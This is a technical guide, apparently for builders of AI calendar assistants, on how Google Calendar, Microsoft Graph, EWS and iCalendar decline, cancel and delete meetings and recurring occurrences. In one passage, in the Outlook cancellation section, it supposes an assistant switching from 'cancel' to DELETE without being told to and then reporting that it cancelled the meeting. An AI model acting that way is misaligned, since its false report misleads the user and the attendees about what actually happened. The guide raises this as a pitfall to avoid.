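The shorter request that worked for Ben might work here too, but Google doesn't state whether `attendeesOmitted` has the same effect on an organizer's copy. Sending all five entries is safer, because if the effect isn't the same, the shorter request would remove the other four people from Ana's list and they would lose their invitations.

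Afterwards, the meeting remains on all five calendars and Ana is still its organizer, so she can move or cancel it later. The others should see that she has declined, but they might mistake this for a cancellation because organizers rarely decline their own meetings. A message such as "Please go ahead without me, Chloe will chair" would prevent that.

If Ana isn't in the guest list, for example because a program created the event and listed only the people she was inviting, she has no response to change. The assistant could add her as declined, but it's simpler to tell the others she isn't coming. If she mainly wants colleagues to see her as free at 14:00, the assistant can set the event's `transparency` field to show her as available. Google doesn't say in its event reference whether this would also change guests' copies, so the assistant should check one afterwards if it can.

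If Ana is leaving the project, she may prefer to hand the meeting over to Chloe, and the API's `move` call can transfer it to Chloe's calendar. Ana would then be at most an attendee, so deleting her copy would no longer cancel the meeting for the group. The call works only for ordinary events, and the assistant would presumably need permission to change both calendars. Ana doesn't need to transfer the meeting if she is only missing one Thursday.

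### Taking one person off the guest list

Ana says, "Take Dev off the budget meeting." Google has no call for removing a guest. The assistant has to read the guest list and send it back without him:

```
GET   /calendars/primary/events/budget7f3a       <- fetch the full list and its etag
PATCH /calendars/primary/events/budget7f3a?sendUpdates=all
If-Match: "3181161784712000"                     <- the etag from the first request
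{
  "attendees": [                                 <- everyone who stays
    { "email": "ben@example.com",   "responseStatus": "accepted" },
    { "email": "chloe@example.com", "responseStatus": "accepted" },
    { "email": "eva@example.com",   "responseStatus": "needsAction" }
  ]
}
```

An assistant that misunderstands the call can remove the wrong guests. If it sends a list containing only Dev, meaning to identify the person to remove, Google replaces the existing guest list with that one. This removes Ben, Chloe and Eva and leaves Dev as the only guest. The request succeeds, so the assistant gets no warning.

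An attendee list that Google has shortened is dangerous for the same reason. If the assistant wrote the shortened list back as the complete one, it could uninvite nearly everybody. Before changing the list, the assistant should check that `attendeesOmitted` isn't true.

The etag identifies the version of the event that the assistant read. If Chloe changes her answer before the second request arrives, that etag should no longer match the event's current one. Google then refuses the request with error 412 and advises the program to fetch the event again and reapply its change. Without the `If-Match` line, the assistant could overwrite Chloe's new answer with her old one.

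For the same reason, the list should keep the other guests' answers. Creating a new meeting without Dev and copying those answers into it is no substitute, because Google warns that a program adding an event with answers already filled in may reset the answers of guests who restrict which invitations reach their calendars. Those guests then won't see the event until they respond to the invitation email.

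Google's references for these calls don't describe what happens on the removed guest's calendar. Under iTIP, Dev should receive a CANCEL that withdraws only his invitation. But `sendUpdates` applies to "guests", and Google doesn't state whether that includes a guest who has just been removed. Since Dev uses Outlook, the meeting will probably stay on his calendar unless an email reaches him. The assistant should set `sendUpdates` to `all`, and Ana may want to tell him herself.

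If Ben asked the assistant to remove Dev, making the change on Ben's own copy of the event could produce a misleading result. In *Google Calender Error Configs*, a thread on the forum of the automation tool n8n, a user who apparently wasn't the organizer tried to rename an event and got no error, but the name didn't change. This was one informal test, and it involved a title rather than a guest list, but it is reason enough not to treat a successful response as proof that an attendee's edit reached the organizer's meeting.

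### Out-of-office events that decline meetings

An assistant can also decline meetings without responding to any of the invitations itself. If Ben says, "Mark me as away on Thursday," and the assistant creates an out-of-office event, that event can make Google decline every invitation that overlaps with it.

```
POST /calendars/primary/events
{
  "eventType": "outOfOffice",
  "summary": "Away",
  "start": { "dateTime": "2026-10-15T09:00:00+01:00" },
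  "end":   { "dateTime": "2026-10-15T17:00:00+01:00" },
  "outOfOfficeProperties": {
    "autoDeclineMode": "declineOnlyNewConflictingInvitations",
    "declineMessage": "I'm away on Thursday"
  }
}
```

Google gives `autoDeclineMode` three values, which would have these effects on Ben, who has already accepted the budget meeting:

| `autoDeclineMode` | The budget meeting | An invitation that arrives tomorrow for Thursday |
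|---|---|---|
| `declineNone` | Ben's acceptance stands | Waits for his answer |
| `declineOnlyNewConflictingInvitations` | Ben's acceptance stands | Google declines it |
| `declineAllConflictingInvitations` | Google declines it | Google declines it |

With either of the first two values, Ana still expects Ben on Thursday. The third declines the budget meeting and everything else he has accepted for that day, including a call he may have planned to join from the train. "Mark me as away" doesn't make clear which he wants, so the assistant should list the meetings he has already accepted and ask whether to decline them. Until he answers, it can create the event with `declineOnlyNewConflictingInvitations`, or with `declineNone` if he might still take calls.

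Focus-time events, which people use to keep hours free for concentrated work, have the same three values. Carrying out a request to "protect Thursday afternoon" can therefore also decline meetings. An ordinary event called "Away" doesn't decline any meetings, and since Google doesn't allow an event's type to be changed after it is created, the assistant would have to create a new event to turn on automatic declining.

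The decline message goes out with every automatic response, possibly to people Ben has never met. Google doesn't state who can read it, but all invitees can see an ordinary note, so it is safer to assume they can read this message too and to leave out where he is going and why.

An out-of-office event will presumably leave Ana's budget meeting in place, with four people expecting her. Google describes the automatic declines as applying to meeting invitations, and the budget meeting is her own event. An assistant that prepares Ana's calendar for a holiday should therefore separately go through the meetings she organizes and ask her which to cancel, move or let the others hold without her.

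Google also doesn't say in its event reference that deleting an out-of-office event reverses the declines it caused. If Ben's trip falls through and he says "remove my out-of-office", the assistant should assume that the budget meeting still lists him as declined. It should offer to accept the meeting again, because otherwise Ana won't know that he can come.

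## Declining, cancelling and deleting in Outlook

Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Outlook, has one call for cancelling a meeting, one for declining it, and two for deleting it. Suppose Ana's company uses Outlook, and she organizes Thursday's budget meeting in it. Her colleagues Ben and Chloe use the same system, Dev uses Outlook at another company, and Eva uses a CalDAV server.

| Call | On Ana's calendar | On Ben's calendar |
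|---|---|---|
| `cancel` | Cancels the meeting for everyone, with a message from Ana if she wants one | Fails with an error and changes nothing |
| `decline` | Undocumented | Declines for Ben and, by default, tells Ana |
| `DELETE` | Removes the meeting and sends everyone a cancellation without a message from Ana | Removes his copy; whether Ana hears of it is undocumented |
| `permanentDelete` | Removes the entry for good; whether the others hear of it is undocumented | Removes his copy for good; whether Ana hears of it is undocumented |

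All four calls need the same permission, `Calendars.ReadWrite`, so a user who lets an assistant decline meetings also lets it cancel them, as with Google Calendar.

### Cancelling Ana's meeting

Ana says, "Cancel Thursday's budget meeting, the figures aren't ready." Her assistant sends this request, where `{ana-event-id}` stands for the identifier of her copy:

```
POST /me/events/{ana-event-id}/cancel
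{
  "comment": "The figures aren't ready yet."   <- optional, goes to all attendees
}
```

According to Microsoft, this call sends the attendees a cancellation and moves the event to Ana's Deleted Items folder. The same call cancels one date of a recurring meeting if the program gives that date's identifier. Everyone gets the same comment, including Dev at the other company, so the assistant should leave out anything Ana would tell only her colleagues.

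If the call succeeds, Graph returns only the code 202, which in web protocols means that the server has accepted the request but may not have finished the work. The assistant can tell Ana that it has cancelled the meeting, but not that the other four have seen the message.

By default, Graph gives an event a new identifier when it moves to another folder, so the old one probably won't work once the meeting is in Deleted Items. A program that may need to find the event again can request permanent identifiers beforehand with the header `Prefer: IdType="ImmutableId"`.

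Two other fields are worth reading before the assistant cancels the meeting. `changeKey` changes whenever the event does, so the assistant can compare its current value with the one from the version Ana saw when she confirmed. CalDAV's schedule tag can make a deletion conditional on the version, but Microsoft's reference for `cancel` lists no equivalent, so the meeting could still change between the check and the cancellation. The second field, `isDraft`, is true if Ana has changed the meeting in Outlook without sending the changes to the attendees. If she has moved it from 14:00 to 16:00 only on her own calendar, the others still expect it at 14:00, and a cancellation comment that mentions 16:00 would confuse them.

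### When Ben's assistant tries to cancel

If Ben's assistant sends the same request for his copy, Graph rejects it with the code 400 and an error message that includes the sentence "You need to be an organizer to cancel a meeting." Ana's meeting and Ben's answer do not change.

`DELETE` provides no such protection. If Ana's assistant deletes her copy, meaning only to clear her afternoon, the call succeeds and the other four get a cancellation. An event can list up to 500 attendees, so the mistake can reach many people. An assistant that intends to cancel a meeting should use `cancel`, even though `DELETE` would also call it off, because `cancel` returns an error if the calendar's owner is only an attendee. In that case, `DELETE` would remove the owner's copy and appear to have worked.

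The error doesn't protect against choosing the wrong calendar. If an assistant working for Ana's delegate mistakenly sends the request for Ana's copy, Graph will probably accept it.

A developer who gets this error may be tempted to switch from `cancel` to `DELETE`. Coombes (2023), in *Cancelling calendar events via MS Graph no longer working*, reported that a program that used to cancel events successfully had started getting the error, although as far as he knew neither the program nor the calendars had changed. A volunteer moderator replied that he needed `DELETE` because `cancel` works only for the organizer, and this became the accepted answer.

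The exchange doesn't establish what went wrong. The program may have been trying to cancel meetings from an attendee's calendar. If so, switching to `DELETE` would avoid the error but remove only the attendee's copy of the meeting. An AI assistant could make the same switch without being told to, then report that it had cancelled the meeting. After the error, it should instead reconsider whose meeting this is and offer to decline for Ben or write to Ana.

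### Declining for Ben

Ben says, "I can't make Thursday. Could we do Friday at the same time?" His assistant can send both the answer and the proposal in one request:

```
POST /me/events/{ben-event-id}/decline
{
  "comment": "I'm travelling on Thursday.",
  "sendResponse": true,                  <- tell Ana
  "proposedNewTime": {
    "start": { "dateTime": "2026-10-16T14:00:00",
               "timeZone": "GMT Standard Time" },
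    "end":   { "dateTime": "2026-10-16T15:00:00",
               "timeZone": "GMT Standard Time" }
  }
}
```

All three parameters are optional. Microsoft describes `comment` as text included in the response, which goes to the organizer. Microsoft doesn't say whether other attendees can see the comment, as they can in Google Calendar, so the assistant should be just as careful about including private reasons.

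`sendResponse`, which defaults to true, determines whether Ana gets an answer. If it is false, her guest list will presumably still show Ben's earlier answer, as it would after "Don't Send" in Outlook.

`proposedNewTime` asks Ana to consider another time without moving the meeting. Graph rejects the whole request with a 400 error in two cases:

- Ana has turned off proposals for this meeting, which makes `allowNewTimeProposals` false. It is true by default.
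- The request includes a proposed time but sets `sendResponse` to false, so there would be no message to carry the proposal.

If the request returns either error, Ben hasn't declined the meeting. If Ana doesn't allow new time proposals, his assistant can send the request again without `proposedNewTime` and put "Could we do Friday at 14:00?" in the comment. A successful request returns 202, again with no details.

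Ana can also indicate that she doesn't want responses by setting `responseRequested` to false. Microsoft doesn't say in its `decline` reference whether `sendResponse` overrides this setting, so the assistant shouldn't promise Ben that Ana will get his answer when `responseRequested` is false.

For a meeting on a Microsoft 365 group's calendar, Graph offers `cancel` and `DELETE` but not `decline`. An assistant trying to remove the meeting would therefore find only calls that may affect the whole group. If Ben only wants to skip the meeting, the assistant should leave the group's entry alone and offer to tell the organizer he won't attend.

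### Whether a declined meeting stays visible

Outlook deletes declined events from the calendar unless the user has turned on a setting to save them, according to Topedia's *Save declined events in Outlook* (2023). Google Calendar keeps them unless the user hides them. "Remove the budget meeting from my calendar" is therefore easier to carry out in Outlook, where declining both informs Ana and usually removes the entry.

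With the setting on, the meeting stays on Ben's calendar with the note "Declined". Outlook shows the hour as free, and other people can't see the entry. Ben can open it to find related documents or chats, or to change his answer if his trip is cancelled.

The setting that keeps declined meetings on the calendar is available only for work and school accounts, according to Microsoft's *Show a declined meeting on my calendar in Outlook*. According to Petri's *Microsoft Outlook Now Lets Users Preserve Declined Meetings on the Calendar*, a news article for IT staff, it works in new Outlook for Windows, Outlook for Mac, Outlook on the web, the mobile apps and Teams. Classic Outlook for Windows, the older desktop program, deletes a meeting when the user declines it there, even if the setting is on.

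Graph is not on that list, and Microsoft doesn't say in its reference for `decline` whether the entry stays. Administrators can turn the setting on for a mailbox by running `Set-MailboxCalendarConfiguration` with the `PreserveDeclinedMeetings` option (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Declined Meetings Show Up in OWA and Monarch*, 2023). Graph may well follow the setting, since it belongs to the mailbox and not to one program. The assistant can check by looking for the event after declining. If it is still there and Ben wanted it gone, the assistant can delete his copy, since Ana already has his answer.

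### Following a meeting instead of declining it

In Outlook, people who can't attend a meeting but want to know what happens can respond with "Follow". Microsoft's *Respond to meetings with Follow* (2024) introduced this option for new Outlook and Teams, alongside accepting, accepting tentatively and declining. Microsoft scheduled it for Outlook's mobile apps between mid-July and mid-August 2026, according to *Follow a meeting option*.

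If Ben follows the budget meeting, Ana gets an email saying he can't attend but wants to stay informed, and Outlook reminds her to record the meeting. Petri reports that Ben's calendar shows the hour as free and that he can open the meeting's chat, recording and transcript afterwards. The other attendees can see his answer too. Microsoft's *Follow a meeting in Outlook* says the Follow option appears only if the meeting has two or more participants and the organizer has asked for responses.

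Following a meeting suits a request such as "I'll miss Thursday, but I need to know what they decide." A plain decline would free the hour, but Ana wouldn't learn that the user wants to know the decision.

An assistant that uses Graph can't choose Follow for Ben, however. Microsoft lists calls for accepting, tentatively accepting and declining an event, but none for following one. Graph's six response values don't include "follow" either, so a program that reads Ana's guest list may not be able to tell a follower from somebody who gave another answer. The assistant can decline with a comment such as "Could you record the meeting for me?", or tell Ben that he can choose Follow himself in Outlook. It should tell him about Follow before declining, because he needs to open the invitation to choose it, and Outlook deletes declined invitations by default.

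### Deleting an entry

`DELETE` is the shortest of the calls:

```
DELETE /me/events/{event-id}
```

A delete request in Microsoft Graph has no body, so the assistant can't add a comment or choose who gets a message. If the request succeeds, Graph returns the code 204 with no content, no matter who organized the meeting.

Microsoft's *Delete event* says that the call removes an event from its calendar and, if the calendar belongs to the organizer, sends the attendees a cancellation. The cancellation doesn't include an explanation, which is another reason to use `cancel` when Ana wants the meeting called off. `DELETE` is the right choice for her private preparation hour because that event has no attendees.

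#### What Ana learns when Ben's copy disappears

Microsoft doesn't say in that reference what happens when a program deletes an attendee's copy. Ana might get a decline, or she might get nothing and continue to see Ben as accepted. The calendar systems and programs that do settle the question differ in their answers:

| How Ben's copy is removed | What Ana learns |
|---|---|
| Deleting it in Google Calendar | Ben has declined |
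| Deleting it on a CalDAV server | Ben has declined, unless the program asks the server not to reply |
| Deleting it in Outlook for Mac | Ben has declined if he chooses "Send", nothing if he chooses "Don't Send" |
| Declining through Graph | Ben has declined, unless `sendResponse` is false |
| Deleting it through Graph | Undocumented |

The Mac prompt described in North Central's instructions makes Ben choose whether to send Ana a response. Graph's `decline` lets the program make that choice, but `DELETE` does not. Outlook may also give organizers a choice, since the forum moderator who answered Liu described an organizer cancelling without sending a notice. Ana's assistant has no documented way to do this through Graph, with either `cancel` or `DELETE`.

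Graph probably sends Ana nothing when a program deletes Ben's copy. Microsoft mentions a message only for deletions from the organizer's calendar, and a program can already answer her with `decline`. This is an inference, which a developer could test in a few minutes with two accounts. Until then, the assistant should decline for Ben first and delete his copy only if it is still on the calendar. If it has already deleted the copy without declining, it should tell Ben that Ana may still be expecting him and offer to write to her.

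### Deleting an entry permanently

Graph's fourth call, `permanentDelete`, removes an event so that the user can't recover it. Microsoft (2025) made it generally available in April 2025, among several additions for developers moving from an older interface. PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool for administrators, also has a version of the call. According to Microsoft's *Remove-MgBetaUserEventPermanent*, the command puts the event in a folder called Purges, which Outlook can't open. Unless the organization has placed a hold on the mailbox to preserve its contents, the event disappears completely after a set period.

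Microsoft's description of the command covers where the event goes, but not who may use the command on a shared meeting or whether anybody gets a message. If Ana's assistant used it on the budget meeting and Graph sent no cancellation, four people would still turn up on Thursday, and she would have lost the entry that listed them. The PowerShell command has a `-WhatIf` option, which reports what the command would do without running it, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the report would mention the attendees.

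An ordinary request to remove a meeting never needs this call. Even if Ana says "delete it permanently", she probably means that the meeting won't happen again, so the assistant should cancel it and leave the entry in Deleted Items. If she really wants no trace of it, perhaps because the description contains confidential figures, the assistant should cancel the meeting before making the call, so that the others know. It should also remember that their copies may contain the same figures.

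### The older interface and its cancellation setting

Before Graph, programs commonly reached Outlook calendars through Exchange Web Services (EWS). Its delete request includes a choice that Graph's `DELETE` doesn't offer:

```
<DeleteItem DeleteType="MoveToDeletedItems"
            SendMeetingCancellations="SendToAllAndSaveCopy">
  <ItemIds> ... </ItemIds>          <- which entries to delete
</DeleteItem>
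```

`DeleteType` determines what happens to the entry. It can go to Deleted Items, go to a recovery area that Microsoft calls the dumpster, or leave the mailbox permanently. `SendMeetingCancellations` determines whether the attendees hear about it. Microsoft's *DeleteItem* makes this second setting compulsory for calendar entries, and Microsoft defines its three values for a meeting on the organizer's calendar:

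| Value | The four attendees | Ana's Sent Items folder |
|---|---|---|
| `SendToNone` | Get no cancellation | Nothing |
| `SendOnlyToAll` | Get a cancellation | No copy |
| `SendToAllAndSaveCopy` | Get a cancellation | A copy of the cancellation |

In all three cases, the meeting leaves Ana's calendar. The setting is compulsory, so a developer can't forget it the way they can forget `sendUpdates` in Google Calendar, but they can still choose the wrong value. With `SendToNone`, the others still expect her, which is seldom what anyone wants for a real meeting.

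Graph removes that danger but can surprise a developer who moves an old program to it. If the company has a program that clears out test meetings with `SendToNone`, replacing its delete requests with Graph's `DELETE` would send every attendee a cancellation. The developer might then try `permanentDelete`, but Microsoft doesn't promise that it is silent.

EWS has a separate cancellation element, `CancelCalendarItem`. Microsoft says that, like Graph's `cancel`, it applies only to the organizer's entry. The definitions of the three cancellation values also mention only the organizer's calendar, so they don't show what Ana would learn if Ben's copy disappeared.

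#### EWS during its retirement

Microsoft is closing EWS in Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook for companies that use Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Exchange Online EWS, Your Time is Almost Up* (2026) set 1 October 2026 as the start of blocking by default and 1 April 2027 as the final shutdown, with no exceptions. On 23 October, Redmond's *Exchange Web Services Enters the Final Mile* (2026) described the retirement as on course for April. Companies that run Exchange Server on their own machines can still use EWS there.

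Until April, an administrator can turn EWS back on with a setting called `EWSEnabled`. Returning it to Null, the default, lets every program use EWS again, according to Microsoft. Setting it to True allows only the programs on an approved list. If there is no list, True blocks every program, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Exchange Web Services retirement with EWSAllowedAppIDs* (2026). To reduce that risk, Microsoft creates a list from the previous 60 days of use for organizations that haven't made their own. That list may leave out programs that run infrequently, according to Microsoft's *Review and configure EWSAllowedAppIDs before Exchange Web Services access changes* (2026). An assistant that cancels meetings once a quarter could therefore stop working.

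In the same notice, Microsoft schedules the introduction of the new list rules to continue until late June 2027, almost three months after EWS is due to close. It doesn't explain the overlap. Microsoft says there will be no exceptions, so developers should plan for EWS to close in April.

TecnoAndroid's *Exchange Online, come riattivare EWS e sbloccare le app*, an Italian news article, reports that programs blocked from using EWS show various errors or repeatedly ask for a username and password. Programs that use EWS include Apple's calendar program for the Mac and older versions of Outlook for Windows. If Ana's assistant depends on EWS and gets such an error, it should tell her that the budget meeting is still on. Re-entering her password won't help if her company has blocked EWS.

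### When Ana can't attend but the meeting should go on

Ana, who organized a Thursday meeting, tells her assistant, "I can't make Thursday, but the others should go ahead." In Google Calendar, the assistant could decline for her without affecting the meeting. In Outlook, Microsoft Graph's `decline` is for answering an invitation, and Ana has no invitation because she is the organizer. Microsoft doesn't say what `decline` does on an organizer's copy. Both `cancel` and `DELETE` would call the meeting off for the others.

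The assistant should therefore leave her entry in place and offer to tell the other four that she won't be there. It could also set the entry's `showAs` field to `free`, so that colleagues looking for a time can see that she isn't tied to this meeting. That doesn't tell anyone she will be absent, so it can't replace the message.

Handing the meeting over to someone else is harder. Google's API can change an event's organizer by moving the event to another person's calendar, but Graph's list of event operations includes nothing comparable. Forwarding the invitation can bring in another person to lead the discussion, but it doesn't make them the organizer.

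If Ana is only missing Thursday, this hardly matters, because Chloe can chair the meeting without organizing it. If Ana is leaving the project, Chloe can send a new invitation for the same time, and then Ana can cancel the old meeting with a comment such as "Please use Chloe's invitation instead." Sending the new invitation first keeps people from thinking the hour is free and booking something else. They will have to respond again, and if the meeting is online, they will need the details in the new invitation.

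Ana could instead make Chloe her delegate, which would let Chloe change or cancel the existing meeting without asking anyone to respond again. But Chloe would also have access to the rest of Ana's calendar, which is more than she needs to manage one budget meeting.

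## One occurrence, the following ones or the whole series

Calendar systems give a recurring meeting one identifier for the whole series and a separate one for each date, and the same command accepts either. An assistant that finds the right meeting, reads the user's role correctly and chooses the right operation can therefore still remove the whole series instead of one occurrence if it uses the wrong identifier.

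Suppose Ana has a weekly review in London on Tuesdays from 10:00 to 11:00, and today is Thursday 8 October 2026. Three of the twelve reviews are past and nine remain.

```
1  22 Sep (past)    4  13 Oct    7   3 Nov    10  24 Nov
2  29 Sep (past)    5  20 Oct    8  10 Nov    11   1 Dec
3   6 Oct (past)    6  27 Oct    9  17 Nov    12   8 Dec
```

British clocks go back on Sunday 25 October, between the fifth review and the sixth. This matters when an assistant shortens the series.

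### How a calendar stores twelve reviews

iCalendar doesn't need twelve entries for this. Desruisseaux (2009), in *Internet Calendaring and Scheduling Core Object Specification (iCalendar)*, defines a rule from which a program calculates the dates, along with ways to leave dates out or change them. If Ana later cancels the review on 1 December and moves the one on 24 November to the next afternoon, her calendar could store this:

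```
UID:review-52c1
DTSTART;TZID=Europe/London:20260922T100000         <- the first review
RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;COUNT=12                         <- weekly, twelve times
EXDATE;TZID=Europe/London:20261201T100000          <- leave out 1 December

UID:review-52c1                                    <- the same series
RECURRENCE-ID;TZID=Europe/London:20261124T100000   <- replaces 24 November
DTSTART;TZID=Europe/London:20261125T140000         <- the new time
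```

RRULE is the recurrence rule, and its COUNT includes the first review. A program applies the rule and then removes the EXDATE dates, so eleven reviews remain and the series still ends on 8 December. The second block is an exception. Its RECURRENCE-ID is the start time the rule originally gave that review, and it stays the same however often Ana moves the review.

A calendar can also record a moved meeting as an excluded date and an extra date. Daboo gives the example of a phone conference on 20 Tuesdays, with two excluded dates and one extra date, which makes 19 meetings. The extra date is the Wednesday after an excluded Tuesday. To the people on the call, the meeting moved by a day, but the calendar contains no exception.

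The UID alone refers to the entire series, so a program has to add a RECURRENCE-ID to specify a single occurrence. If it leaves out the RECURRENCE-ID by mistake, the operation applies to the whole series.

### The CANCEL for one date and for the series

Ana's program could send either of these messages to her four attendees:

| Line | Cancels 13 October | Cancels the series |
|---|---|---|
| METHOD | CANCEL | CANCEL |
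| UID | `review-52c1` | `review-52c1` |
| RECURRENCE-ID | `;TZID=Europe/London:20261013T100000` | Absent |
| ATTENDEE | Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eva | Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eva |
| SEQUENCE | 1 | 1 |
| STATUS | CANCELLED | CANCELLED |

Daboo's own examples of the two messages differ in the same way, apart from their version numbers and times. Both have the status "cancelled", so an assistant that reads Dev's messages has to look at two lines before telling him what has happened:

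| | STATUS is CANCELLED | No STATUS |
|---|---|---|
| **No RECURRENCE-ID** | The whole series is off | Ana has withdrawn Dev's invitation to the series |
| **RECURRENCE-ID** | That date is off for everyone | Ana has withdrawn Dev's invitation to that date |

To cancel several dates, Ana's program can send one message with a separate block for each date. If she is ending the series, it can instead add `RANGE=THISANDFUTURE` to the RECURRENCE-ID of the first date being cancelled. The range is based on the original dates. If Ana had moved the review of 3 November to 12 November and then cancelled everything from 10 November, the moved review would still go ahead because it was originally scheduled for 3 November.

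Exceptions make it less certain which dates the range covers. According to Desruisseaux, a change with this range doesn't affect later dates that have their own block, while Daboo defines a cancellation with this range as covering all later dates. A recipient's program might therefore keep the review that Ana moved to 25 November. Listing every date separately avoids this uncertainty.

Each date can also have its own SEQUENCE number, so a program that discards outdated messages needs to compare versions date by date.

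### Series and occurrence identifiers

In Google Calendar, the review on 13 October might have these fields:

```
"id": "rev52c1_20261013T090000Z"       <- this date only
"recurringEventId": "rev52c1"          <- the series
"originalStartTime":
  {"dateTime": "2026-10-13T10:00:00+01:00"}
"iCalUID": "review-52c1"               <- the same for all twelve dates
```

In Google Calendar, `originalStartTime` serves the same purpose as RECURRENCE-ID. According to Google's developer guide *Recurring events*, it identifies a meeting within its series even after someone has moved that meeting. Microsoft Graph has similar fields and also labels each event with a `type`: `seriesMaster` for the series, `occurrence` for an unchanged meeting, and `exception` for a meeting that differs from the rest.

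| | Google Calendar API | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| The event is the series if | `recurrence` is present | `type` is `seriesMaster` |
| The event is one date if | `recurringEventId` is present | `type` is `occurrence` or `exception` |
| Identifier of the series | `recurringEventId` | `seriesMasterId` |
| Original start of the date | `originalStartTime` | `originalStart`, always in UTC |
| iCalendar identifier | `iCalUID`, shared by all dates | `iCalUId`, different for each date |
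| An ordinary list contains | Single events, series and exceptions | Single events and series |
| To list the separate dates | `singleEvents=true`, or `instances` | `instances` |

In Graph, each occurrence in a series has its own `iCalUId`, so an assistant can use it to match Ana's copy of one review with Chloe's. In Google Calendar, all twelve dates share one iCalendar identifier, so the assistant has to compare `originalStartTime` as well.

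Most scope errors are likely to begin with the ordinary lists. Unless the assistant sets `singleEvents` to true, Google returns the series but not its unchanged dates. The assistant then has only one identifier for the review, `rev52c1`, and the `start` field gives 22 September, the date of the first review. With `singleEvents` set to true, the list includes the separate dates but not the series. Google applies this setting automatically for anyone who can see only when the calendar's owner is free or busy, so the same program can get a series from one calendar and separate dates from another.

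Google's default list also includes dates that Ana has already cancelled, according to Google's *Calendar v3 best practices* (2011) and a more recent copy of Google's parameter descriptions on Docs.rs, a documentation site for programmers. The assistant therefore needs to check each date's status.

### Nine reviews cancelled instead of one

Ana says, "Cancel next Tuesday's review for everyone." Her assistant could send either of these requests:

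```
DELETE /calendars/primary/events/rev52c1?sendUpdates=all                    <- the series
DELETE /calendars/primary/events/rev52c1_20261013T090000Z?sendUpdates=all   <- 13 October
```

The first request removes 45 entries, nine future dates from each of five calendars, and 40 of those removals are mistakes. The second removes five entries, one date from each of five calendars. Both requests are valid, Ana has the right to make them, and Google returns the same empty response to each.

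If Ben's assistant makes the same mistake when he wants to skip 13 October, Ana sees him decline all nine reviews and may reasonably conclude that he has left the group.

Massamiri (2023), in *Delete one of the recurring meetings*, described the organizer's version of this error on a forum for GAM, a command-line tool for managing Google Workspace. Massamiri wanted to cancel one day's occurrence of a meeting held every Wednesday at noon and notify the guests, but in a test the delete command removed every Wednesday meeting. Ross Scroggs replied that a recurring event has one identifier for the whole series and another for each occurrence, with the date attached, and suggested GAM's `singleevents` option for listing the individual ones. Massamiri then ran the same delete command with the identifier for the right day, and it worked.

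The check is to read the event by its identifier just before deleting it:

| Field | `rev52c1` | `rev52c1_20261013T090000Z` |
|---|---|---|
| `recurringEventId` | Absent | `rev52c1` |
| `recurrence` | Weekly, twelve times | Absent |
| `start` | 22 September | 13 October |

If the user means one date, the assistant should continue only if `recurringEventId` is present and `start` falls on the day the user named. In Graph, `type` should be `occurrence` or `exception`. The assistant should check `start` rather than `originalStartTime` because a user who asks to cancel "Wednesday's review" means the review now scheduled for Wednesday.

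The assistant shouldn't create the longer identifier by adding a time to the shorter one. The time is in UTC, so the ending changes from `T090000Z` to `T100000Z` when the clocks go back. Google also describes identifiers as opaque, which means programs shouldn't rely on their format.

When the user hasn't made the scope clear and can't answer in time, cancelling only one date is safer. If Ana wanted to end the series, she can still cancel the eight remaining reviews.

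### Cancelling or declining one date

To cancel the 13 October occurrence in Google Calendar, Ana's assistant can delete it, as Massamiri did. Google's guide describes another way: fetch the occurrence, set its `status` to `cancelled` and send it back. The guide's sample code cancels the first occurrence in the list. For Ana's review, that would probably be 22 September, which is past, so a developer who copies the code has to replace the line that selects the first occurrence with a search for the right date.

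Google tells programs that store their own copy of the calendar to keep a record of each cancelled date for as long as the series exists. A program that deleted the record would recalculate the dates from the rule and show the cancelled meeting on 13 October again.

In Graph, Ana's assistant uses `cancel` with the identifier of the occurrence. The comment sent to attendees doesn't affect what Graph cancels. In Microsoft's sample request, the comment is "Cancelling for this week due to all hands", but if the address contained the identifier of the series master, everyone would receive that comment and lose all the remaining reviews.

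To decline one date in Google Calendar, Ben's assistant changes his response on that occurrence, using the same request body as for a single meeting. In Graph, it can presumably use `decline` with the occurrence's identifier, since `cancel` accepts one. Under iTIP, Ben's answer is a REPLY with a RECURRENCE-ID, and one REPLY can contain a separate block for each date he will miss.

Daboo doesn't require every program to record separate answers for each date. If Ana's program keeps only one answer per person, her guest list may still show Ben as accepted on 13 October. It is useful to include a short note with the decline, such as "I'll be back on the 20th", when the organizer uses an unfamiliar system.

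### Ending the series from a given date

Ana says, "Let's stop the review after 3 November." The first seven reviews should stay and the last five should go. In Google Calendar, her assistant does this by shortening the rule:

```
PATCH /calendars/primary/events/rev52c1?sendUpdates=all
{ "recurrence": ["RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;COUNT=7"] }
```

The series identifier is correct here because the rule belongs to the series. The `recurrence` field is a list that can also contain EXDATE lines, and `patch` replaces the whole list, as it does the guest list. So the assistant should first read the old list and send back any EXDATE lines with the new rule. Otherwise, dates that Ana had excluded could return.

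COUNT includes every review from the first one on, even those already held. If three reviews have passed and Ana says "four more and then we're done", an assistant that sets COUNT to 4 leaves only the review on 13 October. The correct value is 3 + 4 = 7.

#### Time-zone errors in UNTIL

The rule can have an end time, UNTIL, instead of a count. Desruisseaux requires it to be in UTC when the meeting has a time zone, and it is inclusive, so a review that starts at exactly that moment stays. These four values look similar but don't all end the series on 3 November:

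| UNTIL | Time in London | Last review |
|---|---|---|
| `20261103T100000Z` | 3 November, 10:00 | 3 November, as Ana wanted |
| `20261103T090000Z` | 3 November, 09:00 | 27 October, one too few |
| `20261110T100000Z` | 10 November, 10:00 | 10 November, one too many |
| `20261109T235959Z` | 9 November, 23:59:59 | 3 November, as Ana wanted |

The second value comes from using the summer offset. The first review, on 22 September, started at 09:00 UTC, but by November 10:00 in London is also 10:00 UTC, so the rule ends an hour before the review that Ana wanted to keep. The third value is the start time of the first review she wanted to drop. That review stays because UNTIL is inclusive.

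The fourth value follows the method in Google's guide, which ends an example series at 06:59:59 UTC on 17 June. That is 23:59:59 on 16 June in Los Angeles, where the meeting takes place, and the first meeting to drop is on the 17th. For a weekly meeting, any time well between the last date to keep and the first to drop works equally well, and an error of an hour would not change which meetings remain.

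An assistant can end a series too early if it sets the end to "the end of Tuesday" without converting that time to UTC. For a team in Los Angeles, 18:00 on Tuesday is already Wednesday in UTC, so a rule that ends at 23:59:59 UTC on Tuesday drops that evening's meeting.

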